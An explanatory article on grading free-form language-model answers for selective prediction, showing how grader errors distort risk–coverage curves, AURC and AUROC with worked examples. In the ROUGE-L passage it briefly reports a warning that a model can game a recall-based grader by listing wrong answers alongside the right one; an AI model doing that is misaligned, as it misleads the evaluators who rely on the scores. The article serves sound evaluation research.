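# Grading free-form answers when measuring selective risk

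## How a free-form answer becomes a point on a risk–coverage curve

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning system decline some of its inputs, so that it can hold back the answers most likely to be wrong and leave those questions to a person. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that most of the work since then has dealt with classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. Selective prediction is now also applied to large language models, which sometimes produce fluent false statements ("hallucinations") that look just like their true ones.

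Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions. Declining more questions lowers coverage, and also lowers risk if the system declines the ones it is more likely to get wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

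To compute an error rate, we have to decide which answers are errors. For an image classifier, this is a simple check of whether the predicted label equals the true label. A language model that answers "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" in its own words can be right in many ways, few of which match the answer in the test set exactly. The rule, model or person that decides whether an answer is correct is the grader. All the information about correctness in the curve comes from the grader, so the grader's mistakes affect the measured risk.

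### From question to curve

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. A test set supplies a question and a reference answer, which may be a list of accepted answers.
2. The model writes its answer.
3. A scoring method attaches a confidence score to that answer. One simple score, which Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, describe, multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigned to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Many papers report an uncertainty score, which for ranking answers is the same thing with the sign reversed.
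4. The grader compares the answer with the reference and marks it correct or incorrect.
5. A threshold on the confidence score determines which answers the system gives.
6. The researcher moves the threshold through its whole range and plots the coverage and selective risk at each setting.

The reference answer is used only in step 4. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out that the hallucination detectors they discuss never use it; researchers use it to build the labels they test the detectors against. The model answers every question and the grader marks every answer before researchers apply the threshold, so the declining is hypothetical.

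For N questions, let sᵢ be the confidence in answer i and hᵢ its grade, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With the grade written out, the definitions that Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* become, for a confidence threshold τ:

coverage(τ) = (1/N) · Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ τ]

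selective risk(τ) = Σ (1 − hᵢ) · 1[sᵢ ≥ τ] ÷ Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ τ]

Luo and colleagues write an error as f(x) ≠ y, meaning that the prediction differs from the reference. Applied literally to free-form text, this test would treat "Shelley, Mary" and "Mary Shelley" as different answers, so a grader has to decide whether a prediction is an error.

Take ten invented answers, sorted from most to least confident.

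| Rank | Confidence | Grade | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | correct | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | correct | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | correct | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | incorrect | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | correct | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.74 | correct | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.66 | incorrect | 0.7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.59 | correct | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.41 | incorrect | 0.9 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
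| 10 | 0.30 | incorrect | 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.70 lets the first six answers through. Coverage is then 0.6, and one of the six is wrong, so the selective risk is 1/6. Plotting all ten rows, with the risk rounded to the nearest 0.05, gives the curve:

```
risk
0.40 |                                      *
0.35 |                                  *
0.30 |                          *
0.25 |              *               *
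0.20 |                  *
0.15 |                      *
0.10 |
0.05 |
0.00 |  *   *   *
     +----------------------------------------
       0.1 0.2 0.3 0.4 0.5 0.6 0.7 0.8 0.9 1.0   coverage
```

The curve rises at every wrong answer and falls after every right one. If the system declined questions in random order, the curve would on average be a flat line at the overall error rate, which is 0.40 here. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this random-order line as its baseline.

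Papers often squeeze the curve into one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Lower is better. On a finite test set it is the mean of the risks in the last column:

AURC = (1/N) · Σ Rₖ, for k from 1 to N, where Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident answers

For the ten answers this comes to 0.189. A score that ranked all six correct answers ahead of the four wrong ones would reduce it to 0.113. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this quantity as an estimate of the risk a user should expect if the target coverage were picked at random. The result also depends on the method of calculation. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and measures the area underneath, which gives 0.169 for the same graded answers.

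An error adds more to AURC the earlier it is ranked. A wrong answer at rank k raises the risk at k and at every later point, so it adds (1/N) · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N) to AURC. With ten answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293, compared with 0.01 at rank 10.

The other common summary is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as a probability. In terms of confidence:

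AUROC = P(sᵢ > sⱼ | hᵢ = 1, hⱼ = 0)

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct answer ranks higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness would get about 0.5. The AUROC also depends on the grades hᵢ, so changing the grader can change it even when the answers and confidence scores stay the same.

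### Graders that compare words

Exact match, the strictest rule, scores an answer 1 if it is identical to any of the reference answers after a script tidies both texts, and 0 otherwise. Much of the field borrows its tidying rules from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a Stanford reading-comprehension dataset. The official script (Hugging Face hosts a copy) converts text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces.

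Exact match is a strict test even for human answers. *SQuAD* collected several people's answers to each question, treated one as the prediction and kept the others as references. The prediction matched a reference on 77.0% of the test questions. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"), not from real disagreement about the answer. A language model composing a sentence has far more room to differ than these people did, because they were copying a span from a paragraph in front of them.

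Token F1, from the same paper, gives partial credit. It treats each text as a bag of tokens, which means that repetitions count and order does not. If the answer has n tokens, the reference has m, and they share c, then

precision P = c/n, recall R = c/m, F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2c/(n + m)

With several references, the answer keeps its highest F1. The human answers that scored 77.0% on exact match scored 86.8% on F1.

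ROUGE-L takes word order into account. Lin's 2004 package for scoring summaries, *ROUGE*, defines it through the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Recall is LCS/m, precision is LCS/n, and F1 combines them as above. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" has a ROUGE-L of 3/4, while "the gunman kill police" has 2/4. Token F1 gives both sentences 2/3 once the script has removed "the", although in the second the gunman kills the police.

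Lin's definition includes a parameter that weights recall against precision, and the summarisation contests for which he built the package used a value so high that only recall counted. Papers on question answering mostly report the F1 version. The choice matters because a longer answer lowers precision and F1 but, as Santilli and colleagues stress, does not change recall.

### A right answer that scores below a wrong one

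Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". One model correctly answers "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley wrote it in 1818". Another incorrectly answers "Percy Shelley", her husband's name.

The correct answer has seven tokens and shares two with the reference, so its precision is 2/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 4/9. The wrong answer has two tokens and shares one with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. An answer passes if its score is at or above the threshold.

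| Grader | "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley wrote it in 1818" | "Percy Shelley" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0, fails | 0, fails |
| Token F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.44, fails | 0.50, passes |
| Token F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.44, passes | 0.50, passes |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.44, fails | 0.50, passes |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 1, passes | 0.50, fails |

With a threshold of 0.5, token F1 misgrades both answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 marks the correct answer as correct, but still accepts the wrong answer about Percy. No threshold grades both correctly, because the wrong answer has the higher score, and any threshold low enough to accept the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

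Most of the drop in F1 comes from the answer's length. When an answer of n tokens contains a two-word reference in full, its F1 is 4/(n + 2), whatever the other words are. The bare name "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" would have scored 0.8, but a correct answer falls below 0.5 at seven tokens and below 0.3 at twelve. F1 will therefore penalize verbose models but not terse ones.

Punctuation can also lower a score, because the script deletes hyphens without leaving a space. "Mary Wollstonecraft-Shelley" becomes the two tokens "mary" and "wollstonecraftshelley" and scores 1/2, the same as Percy.

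A longer list of references helps somewhat. If the test set also accepts "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", the seven-token answer rises to 0.6 while the Percy answer stays at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.55 separates them. But somebody has to think of the variants in advance, and exact match would still mark the full sentence wrong.

ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 passes any answer that contains all the reference words in the right order. It handles this pair well, but it would also pass "not Mary Shelley but Percy Shelley", and Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can exploit the rule by listing several wrong answers next to the right one. The rule can also fail correct answers when the reference is long. If the only reference were "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", the answer "Mary Shelley" would have a recall of 2/3 and fail.

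### Graders that compare meanings

Embedding methods replace words with vectors. A neural network turns a piece of text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, and the grader computes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

SentenceBERT produces one vector for the whole answer and one for the whole reference, and the score is their cosine similarity. BERTScore pairs each token of the answer with the most similar token of the reference and averages those similarities to get precision, does the same in the other direction to get recall, and combines the two into an F1. Both methods can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, but closeness of meaning is a poor proxy for correctness. For example, "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley" name two married English writers of the same period, so their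 vectors may well be close together.

Entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models, come closer to measuring what a grader has to judge. They take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and return the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Valjakka and colleagues used one as a grader, with the reference as the premise and the answer being graded as the hypothesis, and marked the answer as hallucinated when the probability of entailment fell below 0.5.

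The grade depends on whether the reference or the answer is the premise. With the reference as premise, "Mary Shelley wrote it" does not entail "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley wrote it in 1818", because the reference doesn't give a date. An ideal entailment model would therefore mark this correct answer wrong. This criterion is reference faithfulness, which requires the reference to support everything in the answer. The person who built the test probably wanted factual correctness, which allows true additions. Valjakka and colleagues observe that no threshold on entailment from a reference can separate unsupported true claims from false ones. Swapping premise and hypothesis would pass the Shelley answer, but it would also pass an answer that names Mary Shelley and gets the date wrong by a century.

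AlignScore is intermediate between the entailment models and the judges discussed in the next paragraphs. It is a mid-sized language model trained jointly on entailment, paraphrase, fact verification, question answering and several related tasks, and it returns a single score for how well an answer agrees with a reference.

### Model judges and people

A model judge is a large language model prompted to grade answers. *CrossHallu* (2026), a paper on whether hallucination signals carry over between languages, describes a typical set-up. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It is instructed to look for factual equivalence and accept valid paraphrases, to mark a partly correct answer as hallucinated if it contains a clear factual error, and to trust the reference over common belief on questions about popular misconceptions. It writes one sentence of reasoning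 and then the label. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero and fixed the random seed so that a second run would give the same labels.

Other judges follow different instructions. In a 2024 paper on detecting hallucinations, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the proposed answer to a sentence-length question meant the same as the expected one. Under that instruction, a judge could reasonably accept or reject an answer that adds a true date.

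People can also grade answers, and researchers usually check other graders against human labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that human annotation is expensive and that studies tend to use it only on a small scale. Human graders also need a protocol. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators to compare the answer with the reference first, and allowed them to consult outside sources when the reference could not settle a specific claim.

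The Shelley sentence shows why annotators need such instructions. Mary Shelley finished the novel in 1817, and it was published in 1818. Most people would accept "wrote it in 1818" as loose phrasing, and the example above treats it as correct, but a strict annotator could reasonably fail it under the *CrossHallu* rule about factual errors.

Because people disagree, studies report how far two graders agree, usually with Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters graders when one label dominates, and kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

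κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree. pₑ is the product of their rates of marking answers correct plus the product of their rates of marking answers incorrect. Suppose one person marks six of the ten answers in the earlier table correct, a second person marks five correct, and they agree on nine. Then pₒ = 0.9, pₑ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = 0.8. A grader who marked everything correct would agree with the first person on 60% of the answers but have a kappa of 0. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.808 on 300 answers, so even careful people with a shared protocol differ on some cases.

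### Two thresholds

Exact match, prompted judges and human graders return a label. Token F1, ROUGE-L, embedding similarity, entailment models and AlignScore return a number, and somebody has to choose where to cut it. If r is the score and β the cut, then

h = 1 if r(answer, reference) ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

Sarkar and colleagues grade image captions this way, with a caption-similarity measure as r. (Their printed formula assigns the loss to captions whose similarity is above β, which looks like a slip.)

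β plays a different role from the confidence threshold τ, though the two are easily confused. A system's operator chooses τ to suit the application, and changing it moves the system along a fixed curve, from cautious settings to bold ones. Because β defines which answers count as correct, changing it alters the grades and produces a different curve. Published studies have used different values of β even with the same similarity score.

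Selective risk can be computed with any loss, so one can avoid β by using something like 1 − F1. The result is then an average shortfall in word overlap instead of an error rate, and AUROC still requires a yes-or-no label. A judge that returns a label has no visible β, but it still applies a cutoff between good enough and not good enough. The instructions set that cutoff, or the judge model does where the instructions are vague.

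### Names for the mistakes

A false rejection is a correct answer that the grader marks incorrect. A false acceptance is an incorrect answer that the grader marks correct. Token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 makes one error of each kind on the Shelley pair.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here, because their meaning depends on which label a paper counts as positive. In much of the literature on question answering, the positive label is "correct", so a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. In papers on hallucination detection, the positive label is "hallucinated". For example, Valjakka and colleagues' false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of correct answers that the grader flags as hallucinated, which is the rate of false rejection. Their false-negative rate, FN/(FN + TP), is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader accepts.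 A reader who applies one literature's convention to the other will mistake an overly harsh grader for an overly lenient one.

### Why multiple-choice tests mostly escape

If a question offers four options and the model picks B, the grader only has to compare one letter with another, so the inequality f(x) ≠ y in the textbook definition can be applied literally. The grader doesn't have to recognise paraphrases, decide how to treat true additions, or choose a β. Liu and colleagues list MMLU, GPQA and HellaSwag, three widely used multiple-choice tests, as benchmarks that researchers can adapt to study uncertainty, because the task reduces to classification.

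Some grading error remains because the answer key can be wrong, and because the script may match an answer to the wrong option when a model writes a paragraph without naming a letter. These errors are smaller than the ones in the Shelley table, and a researcher can usually find them by inspection.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of grading free-form answers, but they no longer require the model to produce an answer. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that treated selective question answering as multiple choice, and repeat the objection that this approach overlooks what is distinctive about generating text. Someone who types a question into a chat window supplies no options, and a low selective risk when choosing among four options is weak evidence of how often the model would be wrong when it has to generate the answer.

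## What theory says about grading errors and the measured curve

How much a grader's mistakes distort a risk–coverage curve depends on how many there are and whether they are related to the confidence score. Simple algebra shows that mistakes unrelated to confidence compress the curve and raise its low end but on average preserve the correct ranking of competing confidence scores, and that mistakes related to confidence can make a worthless score look useful.

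### A grader with constant error rates

Two numbers describe the simplest kind of grader. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers it marks correct. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers it marks incorrect. The error rates are constant if both shares stay the same at every confidence threshold, so that a correct answer is equally likely to be marked incorrect whether or not the system was sure of it.

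Suppose that a fraction r of the answers a system gives are wrong. The grader marks an answer incorrect if the answer is wrong and the grader catches it, which happens in a fraction r·q₀ of cases, or if the answer is right and the grader rejects it anyway, which happens in a fraction (1 − r)(1 − q₁). Adding the two gives

measured risk = r·q₀ + (1 − r)(1 − q₁) = (1 − q₁) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1) · r

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for accuracy, and subtracting that formula from 1 gives the formula above. Statisticians call the factor q₀ + q₁ − 1 Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks carry no information about correctness.

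Take an invented grader with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90, so that J = 0.85.

| True risk | Measured risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |

When 30% of answers are wrong, the grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are wrong, and the grader catches 270 of them. It also rejects 35 of the 700 correct answers, so it marks 305 as wrong in total. A researcher who compared only the overall error rate with a human's would therefore think the grader was almost perfect.

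At a true risk of 2%, the grader's mistakes no longer cancel. It catches 18 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 49 of the 980 right ones. It therefore marks 67 answers incorrect, nearly three quarters of which are right, and the measured risk is 6.7%.

No threshold can bring the measured risk below 5%, except by luck on a small sample. Even a system that never made a mistake would have a measured risk of 5%. When the true risk falls fifteenfold, from 30% to 2%, the measured risk falls by a factor of only about four and a half. This is a particular problem for selective prediction, because a system declines questions to reach the low-risk end of the curve, where the measurement is worst.

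The measured risk is too high when the true risk is below (1 − q₁)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when it is above. This crossover is at a risk of one third for the grader in the table. Lee and colleagues give the example of a more lenient judge, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, whose crossover is at 25%.

At the cautious end of the curve, false rejections cause nearly all the measurement error. If q₀ fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the measured risk would drop only from 6.7% to 6.3% at a true risk of 2%, but from 30.5% to 24.5% at a true risk of 30%. A grader that is too lenient therefore understates risk at full coverage and flattens the curve, while one that is too harsh keeps the measured risk above zero even where the system makes no errors.

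The floor can sharply reduce how many questions a system answers when it must meet a risk limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that chooses a confidence threshold from labelled data and accepts it only if a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. When 10% of the labels were flipped at random, the share of questions the system answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. Flipping 10% of labels corresponds to q₀ = q₁ = 0.9, which puts the floor at 10%, so very few thresholds could still pass.

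The paper describes this behaviour as desirable, since the rate at which the system broke its risk limit fell from 0.11 to 0. But that result depends on the kind of grading error. When risk is low, symmetric flips mark more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, which raises the measured risk. If a grader instead accepted a tenth of wrong answers and made no other errors (q₁ = 1, q₀ = 0.9), the measured risk would be nine tenths of the true risk everywhere, and the same method would answer too many questions.

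### The area under the curve

Since AURC is an average of selective risks, it moves by the same linear rule:

measured AURC = (1 − q₁) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true AURC

Luo and colleagues also write AURC as a weighted sum of the individual errors, with weights that depend only on an answer's rank. This form makes the rule easy to see, because the grader replaces each error indicator (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) with a mark whose expected value is q₀ or 1 − q₁, but doesn't change the weights, which average 1.

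The ten invented answers in the previous section had an AURC of 0.189, and an ideal ordering of the same answers had 0.113. With the grader from the table above, the expected measured values are 0.210 and 0.146. Both are too high and the gap between them is 15% smaller, but the better ordering still has the lower AURC. This holds for any two confidence scores on the same answers as long as J is positive. If J were 0, every score would have the same expected AURC, and if J were negative, the order would reverse.

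Narrower gaps are harder to detect. If the random scatter in the measurements stays about the same, a researcher needs roughly 1/J² times as many answers to tell two scores apart, or about 40% more when J is 0.85 and four times as many when J is 0.5.

The guarantee does not extend to comparisons between models, because each model writes its own answers and the grader's error rates may differ between them. Suppose model A is wrong 10% of the time but writes long sentences, and the grader accepts only 85% of its correct answers. Model B is wrong 15% of the time but writes short answers, and the grader accepts 98% of its correct ones. If the grader rejects 90% of wrong answers from both models (q₀ = 0.90), the measured risk is 22.5% for A and 15.2% for B. B appears to be the better model even though it is wrong more often and the grader's error rates are constant within each model's answers.

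A related summary, the prediction rejection ratio, divides a score's gain over random ordering by the gain of a perfect ordering. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, leave its behaviour under grading error to future work. The linear rule answers most of this question when error rates are constant. The expected gain over random ordering shrinks by the factor J for every score, and the denominator is the same for all scores, so their ranking is again unchanged.

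### AUROC shrinks towards one half

AUROC compares the confidence of correct answers with that of wrong answers. With an imperfect grader, researchers can only pair an answer marked correct with one marked incorrect, and either grade may be wrong.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "correct" grades that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "incorrect" grades that are right. Both terms come from medical testing. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, the pairs divide as follows.

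| Grades in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked correct has the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | PPV × NPV | AUROC |
| Both wrong | (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV) | 1 − AUROC |
| One right, one wrong | the remainder | 0.5 |

A pair with one wrong grade contains two correct answers or two wrong ones, so either member is equally likely to have the higher score. Weighting each chance by its share and simplifying gives

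measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(PPV + NPV − 1)

Santilli and colleagues derive a longer form of this sum in an appendix. They label the two shares TPR and TNR, which normally mean sensitivity and specificity, but their definitions are those of PPV and NPV. A reader who relied on the labels and put in q₁ and q₀ could get quite a different number, as an example below shows.

They add that the ranking of scores stays the same if TPR · TNR > FPR · FNR, where FNR = 1 − TPR and FPR = 1 − TNR. This condition is equivalent to PPV + NPV > 1 and to J > 0.

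Their main text calls the measured AUROC in this case "unbiased", but the appendix describes it as biased toward 0.5. By "unbiased" they seem to mean, correctly, that the errors don't favor one confidence score over another. In the usual statistical sense the estimate is biased, as Ielanskyi and colleagues say, because its expected value differs from the true AUROC for any score better or worse than chance.

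The shrinkage also depends on how many answers are correct. Let π be the true share of correct answers and m the share that the grader marks correct. Then

PPV + NPV − 1 = J × π(1 − π) / [m(1 − m)]

Suppose a grader flips 10% of its labels at random, so that J = 0.8, and the true AUROC is 0.80.

| Share of answers that are correct | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.65 |
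| 98% | 0.55 |

An example with 100 answers shows the reason for the decline. If 90 are correct, the grader wrongly rejects 9 of those and catches 9 of the 10 errors. Half of the 18 answers it marks incorrect are therefore correct, so even a perfect confidence score cannot cleanly separate those 18 from the rest. Using q₁ and q₀ in the formula instead of PPV and NPV would give 0.74 in every row.

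Ielanskyi and colleagues reach a simpler formula. They flip each label with probability p, regardless of the answer, and get

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

This equals 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − 2p), so it agrees with the formula above when PPV = NPV = 1 − p, which for random flips happens when half the answers are correct. Their derivation states a "class balance assumption" at this point, but their main text presents the formula without it, and the formula gives 0.74 for 10% flips at any accuracy. The omission matters because several of the models they tested got more than 90% of their SQuAD answers right according to the judges, and the formula is most optimistic at accuracies that high.

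With clean labels, AUROC has a reputation for being stable as the mix of cases changes. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) recommends it because it is the only metric in the paper's comparison that is mostly independent of how common the positive class is. AUROC loses this advantage when the grader is imperfect. A confidence score that worked equally well for a weak model and a strong one would appear to work worse for the strong one, because the strong model has fewer answers graded incorrect, and a larger share of them are correct answers that the grader wrongly rejected.

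Earlier work on training classifiers also found that the ranking can survive label errors. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) found that one can optimise AUROC using corrupted labels without knowing how often they are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits the 2015 work with showing that the best scorer is the same for corrupted and clean labels. The 2019 paper describes corruption by the share of wrong labels within each labelled group, which is equivalent to giving PPV and NPV.

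These results all describe averages over the grader's random mistakes, but a study usually grades its answers only once. In a single run, a model judge's mistakes may happen to fall mostly on the answers that one score ranked highly. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend computing AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Averaging reduces the error due to chance, but the average is still closer to 0.5 than the true value is.

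### When the mistakes follow the confidence score

The analysis so far assumes that the grader treats confident and unconfident answers alike. Lee and colleagues similarly assume in their main analysis that a judge's behaviour depends only on whether the answer is correct, though they note that response length and style might also influence it.

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan work out the general case, in which every item has its own chance of getting the wrong label. Their formula for the share of positive labels averages over all those chances. Applied to the answers above a confidence threshold τ, it gives the familiar rule with moving parts:

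measured risk(τ) = [1 − q₁(τ)] + [q₀(τ) + q₁(τ) − 1] × true risk(τ)

Here q₁(τ) and q₀(τ) are the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the answers the system gives at threshold τ. As the threshold rises, the measured risk may fall because the system makes fewer errors or because the grader rejects fewer correct answers, and the curve looks the same in either case.

Answer length is an obvious way for this to happen. Token F1 penalizes long answers, and so does a confidence score that multiplies token probabilities. A long correct answer can then get both a low confidence score and a failing grade because of its length. Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias.

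In another invented example, half the answers are short and half are long, and 20% of each half are wrong. The confidence score ranks every short answer above every long one and orders answers at random within each half, so it is unrelated to correctness. The grader never accepts a wrong answer (q₀ = 1), but it accepts 98% of correct short answers and only 80% of correct long ones.

| Answers | True risk | Correct answers falsely rejected, as a share of the group | Measured risk |
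|---|---|---|---|
| Short half | 20% | 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6% | 21.6% |
| Long half | 20% | 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% | 36.0% |
| All | 20% | 8.8% | 28.8% |

Declining the long half halves coverage without reducing the true risk, but the measured risk falls by a quarter, from 28.8% to 21.6%. The measured AUROC is 0.59, while the true value is 0.50.

Suppose a rival score has a true AUROC of 0.60 and is unrelated to length. The grader's mistakes are independent of this score, so the shrinkage formula applies, with PPV = 1 and NPV = 0.200/0.288 = 0.69. The rival's measured AUROC is 0.57, so a leaderboard would wrongly rank it below the uninformative score. In this example, a score unrelated to length needs a true AUROC of about 0.63 to tie with the uninformative score.

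The direction of the error depends on the confidence score. If an equally uninformative score gave higher confidence to long answers, its measured AUROC under the same grader would be 0.41, and declining the shorter half of the answers would appear to raise the risk to 36%.

Santilli and colleagues prove the general point using the same pairs. A comparison still involves two right grades, two wrong ones or one of each, in the same proportions. But the chances in the last column of the table now depend on how the grader's mistakes relate to confidence, as well as on which answers are really correct. If the grader tends to wrongly accept confident answers and wrongly reject unconfident ones, the answer marked correct becomes more likely to have the higher confidence, regardless of whether either answer is really correct. The size of this effect depends on how strongly each confidence score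 is related to the mistakes, so grading errors can change how the scores rank.

They conclude that errors in a score's favour make the measured AUROC higher than the true one. Their inequalities support the slightly weaker claim that the measured AUROC exceeds the shrunken value from the earlier formula, because each chance exceeds its value in the independent case. The measured AUROC exceeds the true one only if this increase is larger than the shrinkage.

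A perfect score shows this clearly, because no measured value can exceed 1. In the length example, suppose a score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and short correct answers above long correct ones. The shrinkage formula would predict a measured value of 0.85. Ranking the short correct answers higher raises it to 0.92, which is still below the true value of 1. The grader's errors therefore raise the measured value of a useless score by 0.09 and lower that of a perfect score by 0.08, even though they favour both scores.

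Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for this case too. In terms of PPV and NPV, it comes to

measured AUROC = A₁ × PPV × NPV − A₂ × (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV) + 0.5 × [(1 − PPV) + (1 − NPV)]

where A₁ is the true AUROC among the answers that the grader marked rightly and A₂ is the true AUROC among those it misgraded. They conclude that the distortion depends on how many answers the grader gets wrong and on whether the score ranks those answers as well as it ranks the others.

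The formula leaves out the distortion from pairs with one wrong grade. As in the independent case, it assumes that the accepted answer in such a pair has a 0.5 chance of having the higher confidence. The derivation justifies this by symmetry, but the symmetry doesn't hold when there is a mutual bias. In the length example, most of the wrongly rejected answers are long, so when one is paired with a correctly accepted answer, the accepted answer has the higher confidence 73% of the time. The formula predicts a measured AUROC of 0.52, while direct calculation gives 0.59, and most of the distortion comes from these pairs. The paper reports a simulation on synthetic data in which the formula showed no practical bias, but a simulation would only expose this gap if the mistakes were related to the score.

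### Where the dependence comes from, and how much it can mislead

The confidence score and the grade are normally produced without access to each other, so Santilli and colleagues infer that any relation between the score and the grader's mistakes must come from some property of the question or the answer. Their main example is length. They also suggest rare words, which can make a model less certain and reduce the overlap with the reference. Using the same model to supply the confidence score and judge the answers would be another source of such a relation, since the model may misjudge an answer for the same reason that it was overconfident in it. A judge that is fairly accurate overall could then still bias the comparison towards one confidence score.

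Grading mistakes that depend on the answers do not always ruin the measurement. Menon and colleagues show that for a broad class of label noise, including noise that varies from item to item, a method that finds the best ranking for the noisy labels also finds the best one for the clean labels. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in medical data, restates the central condition that an item more likely than another to be truly positive must also be more likely to get a positive label.

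Answers that are more likely to be correct must also be more likely to pass grading. Length bias can easily violate this condition. If the long answers in the example were correct 82% of the time and the short ones 80%, the grader would pass 65.6% of the long answers and 78.4% of the short ones, reversing the order.

Even when the condition holds, it protects only the best possible score. Researchers mostly compare imperfect scores, and one that tracks the grader's preferences can still rank above one that tracks correctness. If the long answers were correct 79% of the time and the short ones 80%, the order would be intact, but a score based only on length would still look far better than it is.

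If nobody knows which labels are wrong, even a few errors leave a wide range of possible true results. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calculates such ranges for COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its labels miss people who reoffended without being caught. The tool's observed AUROC is about 0.69. For white defendants, if the assumed level of hidden reoffending is 0.05, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 0.12, it could be anywhere from 0.51 (almost useless) to 0.84 (very good). The true value is higher than the observed one if the hidden reoffenders tend to have high risk scores, but whether they do can't be determined from the observed labels.

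Selective risk has a similar worst case, which gets worse as coverage falls. If the grader misgrades a fraction ε of all answers, the measured risk at full coverage can be off by at most ε. At coverage c, all of those mistakes might fall among the answers the system gives, so the measured risk can be off by as much as ε/c (if ε is smaller than c). A grader that agrees with careful humans on 97% of answers could therefore be off by 15 percentage points at a coverage of 0.2. Constant error rates would produce a much smaller error, but we can't rule out this extreme case from overall agreement alone.

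The algebra treats q₀, q₁ and their relation to the confidence score as given. Their values for token F1 on trivia questions, or for a particular judge and prompt, have to be measured, so both Santilli and colleagues and Ielanskyi and colleagues also ran experiments. Estimating the error rates directly requires grading a sample of the same answers more carefully, then measuring how often the original grades are wrong, separately for correct and incorrect answers and at different levels of confidence.

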